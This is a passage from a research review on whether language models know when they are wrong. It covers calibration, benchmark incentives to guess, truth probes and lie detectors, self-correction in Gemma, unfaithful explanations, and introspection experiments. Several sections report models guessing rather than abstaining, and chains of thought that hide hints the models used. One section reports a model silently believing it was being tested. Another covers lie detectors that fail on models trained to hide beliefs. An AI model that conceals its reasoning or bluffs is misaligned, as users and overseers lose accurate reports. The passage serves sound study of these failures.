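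On familiar questions, training gave the model evidence about which of its answers are right. Yax and colleagues compare this to third-person knowledge, like that of a teacher who has seen a student's marks and knows which topics the student gets wrong. Consistency is closer to first-person knowledge, since it depends on the model's own state and is available for any question. It is a useful signal, as the correlation of 0.81 on medical questions shows, but it is weakest on confident mistakes, where a warning would matter most.

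The experiment tested only small models answering multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. A larger model that can reason at length might find evidence against its first answer, for example by recalling a related fact. Even if it can, it may not do so when asked to review an answer.

### Why models answer when they don't know

A model with a good estimate of its own accuracy might still answer when that estimate is low. Kalai and colleagues explain this in two parts, one about base models and one about what happens after pretraining.

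The first part is the link described earlier between generating statements and classifying them as valid or not. A base model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will produce errors. The same inequality implies that a base model can avoid all errors about facts it cannot learn only if δ is large, which means that the model is poorly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues dispute some writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Since later training can move a model away from imitating text, they need another explanation for why hallucinations persist after that training.

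They attribute this to the way tests award points. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. If one model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores about 64, ranking higher on a leaderboard despite making about 36 false statements.

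Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a decent answer with invented details. They propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The three-point deduction discussed earlier corresponds to a target of 75%. A tester could then raise the target and see whether the model abstains more.

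*Innovation* (2026) raises a problem with the earlier version of the theory that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. That version defines truth only by the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, and assuming that the training text contains no errors.

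A more serious worry about the second part is that the survey of benchmarks shows an incentive to guess but does not measure its effect. Differences between companies' models suggest that developers have some choice about whether to train for the benchmarks' scoring rules. Better scoring also can't give a model information it lacks. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 97% will still answer "Sydney" when the confidence target is 75% or 90%. Penalties for wrong answers should reduce guessing when the model's probabilities show its uncertainty, but they would do little about errors the model makes consistently.

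### Guess rates in late 2026

At least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

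The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for a revised version released in October 2026, defines it as

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so "guess rate" is a clearer name. The figures below come from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

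| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The 59% in the first row is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Because it failed to answer only 21% correctly, its guess rate was 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A model that got 20% right and had a guess rate of 30% would look more careful, but it would answer 24% of the questions wrongly, twice as many as Claude Fable 5.2.

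A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would score 0%. The small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can tell which of its answers are right, unless one also knows how many questions it got right. Carbon's 11% is more impressive because Carbon also led the benchmark when it came out, so it can't have declined nearly every question.

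Artificial Analysis says its overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low guess rate. For a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40, one more guess would add 0.1 points to its index score if right and subtract 0.125 if wrong. The guess would therefore raise its expected score only if the chance of being right were above about 56%, whereas under ordinary grading any chance would be enough.

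Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guess rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra was tested after a revision that removed many questions most models could answer, so its rate of 59% does not show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, later changed to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Figures so far from 51% must come from a different kind of test or a different definition.

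Effort settings complicate comparisons between models. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, a difference as large as the one between Carbon and Argon. The labels are not standardized either. "High" was Argon's top setting (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), while the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for a setting called "max". Still, a change like Carbon's is far too small to explain the gap between 11% and 59%.

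More reasoning could raise the rate by leading a model to give doubtful answers it would otherwise have withheld. But the rate can also rise even if the model gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 45. Its rate is 10%, because it answered 5 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If more reasoning lets it correctly answer 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gets 5 wrong, but out of 30 it didn't get right, so its rate rises to 17%.

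## Signals of truth and error inside the network, 2022 to 2026

If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and always reports high confidence, nothing in its output reveals the mistake. But the network might still process that answer differently from a correct one. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such differences in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token.

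### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers, and for each token, every layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each list contains 5,376 numbers. A layer can use the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones.

To train a probe for truth, researchers run labeled statements through the model and save the list x from one layer at one token, often the last. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from x. The simplest kind is linear:

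p = σ(θ·x + b)

The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight in θ, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along that direction get a higher probability of being true. Using the probe doesn't change the model.

If a probe accurately classifies new statements as true or false, the model's activations contain information that separates the two labels. The model may not use that information. The information also may not be about truth, because the probe can learn anything that correlates with truth in the training statements.

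### Contrast-consistent search

People can label only statements whose truth they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore trained a probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to lower the average, over all questions, of

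loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second is large when neither is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every input if the second term were missing, or 0 for every input if the first were missing. The final prediction is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the probability of "yes" in the first row is 0.85.

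A probe could also reach a loss of zero just by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favoring one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the most interesting result because the activations apparently stayed informative when the answers got worse, but it rests largely on one model, since most of the others weren't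 misled.

Consistency alone can't show which group is the true one (the first two rows of the table have the same loss), so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and took the better result. More seriously, the two groups may have nothing to do with truth. For example, if the activations allow it, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse otherwise, and its loss would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that consistency can pick out features other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

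### Truth directions and the word "not"

Training on labeled statements avoids this problem, but the classifier can learn something other than truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network, or probe, to classify statements as true or false from the activations of two open models. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't rely on features of one subject. It could still separate true statements from false ones. But B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes failed even on negated versions of their own training statements, according to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but not "Paris is not in France" probably isn't detecting truth.

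Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest what that might be. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and plain sentences about where cities are tend to be true when they pair associated words. Adding "not" reverses whether a sentence is true but leaves the association unchanged. Suppose, to simplify, that the activations for a statement are two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and one for association (3 or −3). Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe uses the direction from the average of the false statements to the average of the true ones. Training it on the two plain sentences in the table gives weights of (2, 6). Training it on all four gives (2, 0), because the associations cancel out. A positive score means "true".

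| Statement | Activations | Score, trained on plain sentences | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |

The first probe gets both negated sentences wrong, even though the activations contain a signal that perfectly separates true sentences from false ones. A probe can therefore fail on "not" because of its training examples, so its failure doesn't show that the network doesn't distinguish true from false.

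In Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements often separated clearly, but not always along the same direction. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the two directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. They take this as a sign that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

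Negated sentences about cities help distinguish probes that detect truth from probes that merely detect probable text. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in these sentences, so a probe that measured only probability would usually be wrong about them.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the signal. In one experiment, the prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced the activations at the end of the sentence about Chicago with those from the same prompt about Toronto, a method called activation patching, and this pushed the model toward "TRUE". In other experiments, they edited activations along the directions their probes had found, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The Othello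 experiment provided the same kind of evidence for board positions, but these results cover only short, simple statements.

### Right answers the model does not give

Errors in a model's own answers are harder to detect, because the model may not know the truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, first released in 2024, detected errors better than earlier methods by probing activations at the exact words of the answer, such as "Sydney" in a longer reply. They also found that a model can encode the correct answer while consistently giving a wrong one. A probe might therefore catch some errors that sampling several answers misses. But their probes generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single, universal truth signal.

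A probe can also succeed by recognizing hard questions, which wouldn't require access to what the particular model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predicted from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations for the same question. Both did about equally well overall, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This fits the small model-specific component that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022.

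### Changes of wording and of character

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found that truth signals weaken as statements look less like familiar text. Even a probe trained on the unfamiliar versions did poorly, which suggests that the model's own representation is less robust there, whereas the failures on statements with "not" could be blamed on the probes.

Changing the instructions can make a probe less reliable. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations that followed the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.815, but fell to 0.650 when the question was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions, so that any differences had to come from the instructions. These differences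 lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. After Jang and colleagues removed those directions from the probe's weights, its AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802. A probe trained directly on that question got 0.805, which shows that the activations still contained the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

This only partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, because asking "Is this answer incorrect?" changes only the word used to give the same verdict. It doesn't change whether the answer is true, as adding "not" does in "Paris is not in France."

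*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models role-playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. This isn't surprising on the simulator view, because the network has to track what the character believes as well as what is true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on ordinary prompted lies, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

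### Correctness or the model's verdict

Models usually endorse their right answers and reject at least some of their wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness might instead be detecting the model's own verdict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates the two by comparing right answers that a model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, whereas a probe for the model's verdict should score the endorsed wrong ones higher. In one illustration of an endorsed wrong answer, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether this is correct.

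Lu used four open models with up to 14 billion parameters and read the activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model whether the answer was correct. Lu trained the probes using only correctness labels, first on mathematics with tests on questions about films, then the reverse. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order was between 0.567 and 0.874.

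Lu also computed one direction for the verdict, averaging over right and wrong answers, and another for correctness, averaging over endorsed and rejected answers. The verdict direction carried over between subjects in every test. The correctness direction put the answers in the wrong order in all of those tests, and even within a single subject it beat chance in only one of eight cases.

The sample is deliberately hard. The model's verdict is wrong in every conflict case, so any evidence behind the verdict supports the wrong conclusion. The same probe could still be useful on ordinary answers, where the verdict is right more often. But it would tend to miss the errors that the model misses, which are the most valuable ones for a probe to catch. Lu tested only linear directions, so a more flexible probe might do better.

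### How Gemma judges its own answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of where a model's verdict on its own answer comes from. It borrows the distinction between first-order and second-order systems from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, which can conflict with the choice. The paper compares this to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that the one they just said is wrong.

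In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system could never detect its own errors, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token. That seems too strong, since the most probable answer might have a probability of only 0.3. The system could flag every answer below some threshold, but it couldn't rank a different answer above the one it gave.

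In a three-step experiment, Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and stated its confidence. It then received each question with its own answer and replied Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received its verdict and gave its best attempt at the correct answer.

Gemma was right 75.5% of the time at first. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

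| | Approved | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

Of the 93 answers Gemma flagged, 78 were wrong. Its approval was much less informative, since about 82% of approved answers were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers. Gemma approved 167 of the 245 wrong answers.

Gemma was much better at rejecting mistakes that it hadn't made, presumably because its own mistakes are the ones it rates as most plausible. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject.

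Gemma's verdicts depended on more than the token probabilities, which supports a second-order account. Among wrong answers, these probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would approve no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while its stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.737).

Kumaran and colleagues then trained a probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer. These activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they can't reflect the request to verify, which comes later. The probe still predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 among wrong answers. Gemma had apparently done most of the evaluation before it was asked to verify the answer.

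These figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and Gemma approves two thirds of its errors. Its stated confidence was no better than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.74 and 0.76). So the second evaluation may be partly independent of the first but no closer to the truth. Kumaran (2026) found a similar pattern in the newer Gemma 4 31B in a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it or abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than they predicted whether it was correct (0.66). This fits well with Lu's results.

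### Does Gemma use the signal?

Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma's network on 1,000 questions and measured the effect with d′, a score that is 0 when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Gemma normally scored 1.17. When they replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, the score fell to 0.09, as expected, because the model no longer had information about what the answer was.

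They then restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the last token of the answer brought back essentially all of the lost ability, with the largest effect at layer 15. Restoring the line break brought back 74% at layer 30. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, so the model doesn't use the verdict at that position, even though a probe could read it there.

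However, removing information from the line break by replacing its activations with an average had almost no effect. Doing the same at the last token of the answer severely disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers. At layer 27 this disruption was weakening and d′ was back to 0.82, but replacing the line break's activations as well lowered d′ to 0.31. The line break therefore seems to hold a usable copy of some information that is also in the answer's last token.

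The restored activations might contain a finished evaluation of the answer, or only enough information for later layers to evaluate it. The probe's success makes the first possibility more likely, but the patching results alone are consistent with both.

### Knowing which errors can be fixed

The second answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved, but in both groups only about a third of the new answers were right. Detecting an error made Gemma more likely to change its answer, but apparently did not help it find the right one.

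Because decoding was greedy, random sampling cannot explain the gain, but the change of prompt could. The first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers often included it, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the verdict.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the activations at the line break could predict which corrections would succeed. On 856 errors where Gemma changed its answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.614, meaning it scored a fixed error above an unfixed one only about 61% of the time. Stated confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance. But a classifier given only the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, so the probe's real advantage may be slight.

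The probe scored much higher, 0.81 to 0.86, when the wrong answers came from another model. Gemma could usually answer those questions correctly, so the probe may have been detecting whether Gemma could answer them at all. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.679 on its own changed errors.

### Silent recovery from inserted errors

Gemma gave its first answers without working, but a reasoning model can also make mistakes in its chain of thought. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the chains of thought of four open reasoning models. On school math problems, three models from DeepSeek's R1 family openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. But in 55% to 78% of cases, the error persisted through the whole chain of thought and the final answer was still right.

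Phan and colleagues took the average difference in activations between these recoveries and ordinary runs, and called it the critique vector. Adding it to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. They also tested whether the models were remembering answers or solving the problem again. The effect persisted on new problems and when they hid the question.

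Such recoveries were much rarer when the errors were the models' own. Phan and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% or less, but they counted all problems, including those where the reasoning was correct. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model recovered on about 11% of the school problems on which it reasoned incorrectly. That is still far below the rate for inserted errors, perhaps because a model that can do arithmetic would rarely make an error like 3 + 4 = 6 itself.

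## Asking a model to explain itself, 2022 to 2026

Few users can read a network's activations, so the obvious way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it. Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* includes a 2022 transcript in which a user asked an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 whether AI or humans were answering the questions. The model said humans were. The user then asked whether these humans were well paid, how they replied so quickly, and whether they chose from replies that GPT-3 had prepared. The model answered that they worked unpaid because they wanted to help people, and that they used pre-written replies, which they sometimes adjusted by hand. The user concluded that people were secretly supplying the understanding that the software lacked.

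In fact, the network had written all of it. The user had phrased the questions as if humans were involved, and GPT-3 mostly went along with whatever a question assumed. It answered that OpenAI did not need to rename its platform, and a few questions later that it should. When the user asked whether one of its contradictions was intentional, it answered yes, and soon agreed that it had lied. Humans had presumably written most of the answers in its training text, so "humans" would be a likely reply no matter what was producing it.

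Current models still have little self-knowledge. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that a chat service normally supplies. The models could identify their family, but not their size class or version. Those instructions normally contain this information, so a correct answer in an ordinary chat shows only that the model can read it there. Variengien suspects that models' ideas about themselves come mostly from what people have written about earlier models.

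### Reasons for an answer and causes of it

"Why did you say Canberra?" can be a request for reasons to believe that Canberra is Australia's capital, such as that the country's parliament sits there, or for an account of how the network produced the word. A reader can check the reasons in an atlas, but checking the account requires looking inside the network or changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer.

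In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had GPT-3 and three similar models answer questions about short passages and explain their answers. Some explanations misstated the passage, and others were accurate but did not support the answer. For example, InstructGPT correctly reported that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

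The simplest test used made-up stories. One contains the sentences "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the question is who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, its explanation supported its answer 95% of the time but matched the story only 52% of the time. The published percentages imply these counts for the 250 questions:

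| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation matches the story | 120 | 9 |
| Explanation misstates the story | 17 | 104 |

When the explanation matched the story, 93% of the answers were right, compared with 14% when it didn't. This makes sense because true premises cannot validly lead to a false conclusion, so an explanation that really supports a wrong answer has to misstate something. Checking only whether the explanation supported the answer barely helped, since 56% of the answers with supporting explanations were right, compared with 55% of all answers.

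Ye and Durrett trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using rough automatic measures of how well the model's explanation matched the passage. This improved results on all three of their sets of questions. But the classifier was a simple external verifier, since it had the passage to compare with. When a model answers from memory, the user has to look the facts up, though an explanation still helps by giving them more claims to check.

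In this test, InstructGPT explained its answer after choosing it, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A model that explains first can use the explanation when it answers. On the same stories, explaining first raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 from 72.0% to 86.9%, but lowered that of OPT, an open model, from 40.5% to 29.6%. Even when an explanation can change the answer, it may not be an accurate record of what produced the answer.

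### Causes that explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with several worked multiple-choice examples, reordered so that the right option always came first. The models followed the pattern, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, misleading cues such as this one or a user's suggested answer lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

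One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without a misleading cue, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With a cue that favored "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. The cue changed the stated reasons along with the answer. Those reasons may well have helped produce the answer, but they don't show why the model produced them.

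These experiments reveal a cause by changing the prompt. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for one inside the network, by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, mapped which parts influenced which, and tested the map by strengthening or suppressing parts of the original. Two paths ran in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as roughly 36 plus 60 and arrived at about 92.
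- The other handled the last digits. It combined 6 and 9 and found that the sum must end in 5.

Later layers combined the two results to produce Claude's answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

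Claude's explanation misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, but it soundly justified the answer, 95, because the school method is valid and Claude applied it correctly. Claude presumably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by predicting the results of sums. Nothing in that training requires its description to match its method. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that humans may not really know how they do math in their heads either.

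### Hints that reasoning models use

A reasoning model's chain of thought might be more faithful, since the model writes it while working on the problem. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. They counted a model as having used the hint if it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

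Such a chain of reasoning can look like an independent derivation of the answer. If a user suggests option C and the model writes a page of argument ending in C, the user may take this as confirmation, even though the model might have argued for B if the user had suggested B.

But the models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed the model using it. So the chain of thought is probably better evidence of how a model reached its answer on hard problems, where the model depends on it, than on easy ones.

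Newer methods search a model's activations for what it leaves unsaid. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, even if they are false, so the researchers also checked such cases by other methods.

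*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can report a small set of their internal representations and reason flexibly with them, while much more processing happens automatically. If Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 is part of that automatic processing, Claude could produce the sum without being able to describe how it did so.

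### Self-descriptions that predict behavior

Some self-descriptions are accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model choosing between apartments might learn to give light three times as much weight as noise. The models then reported their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge about apartments. Anyone who read a model's report could also predict its later choices. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been reporting facts about themselves stored during training, rather than observing their own process as they chose.

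Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, such as the second character of their answer to a prompt. A model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior did. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by further training, its predictions shifted toward the new behavior. However, their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, reports that models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and that the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

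*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the second model in such a comparison may do worse simply because it differs from the first, for example in its original training data. The study therefore accounted for how similar the models were to each other. It asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

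Researchers also disagree about whether models introspect when they report their own temperature setting. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model's description of its "creative" writing process is not introspection, but that a model correctly working out its own temperature is a minimal example of it. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a higher standard: the model's process must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They had models judge the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models, and found no meaningful introspection by this standard. This seems the right standard for the present question, because a model's report adds nothing if any reader could tell from a wild sentence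 that the temperature was high.

### Injected concepts

Models train on many human descriptions of inner life, so they can describe an internal state convincingly whether or not they have it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in 2025, avoids this problem by putting a known state into the network and asking the model about it. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

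1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The difference is a vector that represents "dust".
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials.
3. In those trials, add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and replies.
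4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own writing. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

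In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector was clearly affecting its words, even though the model denied detecting it. Stronger injections made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. To check whether the vectors made the model say yes to everything, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions, and the vectors did not increase its "yes" answers. The vectors might also have made the model more likely to mention the concept, and saying "yes" was the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

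In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey made a model's reply consist of an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a real memory of an intention would.

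### A prompt that raised detection

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ability in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the model could detect the injection only through its stored activations. The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" instead of counting its replies.

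| Background in the prompt | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document on how a model could access its earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

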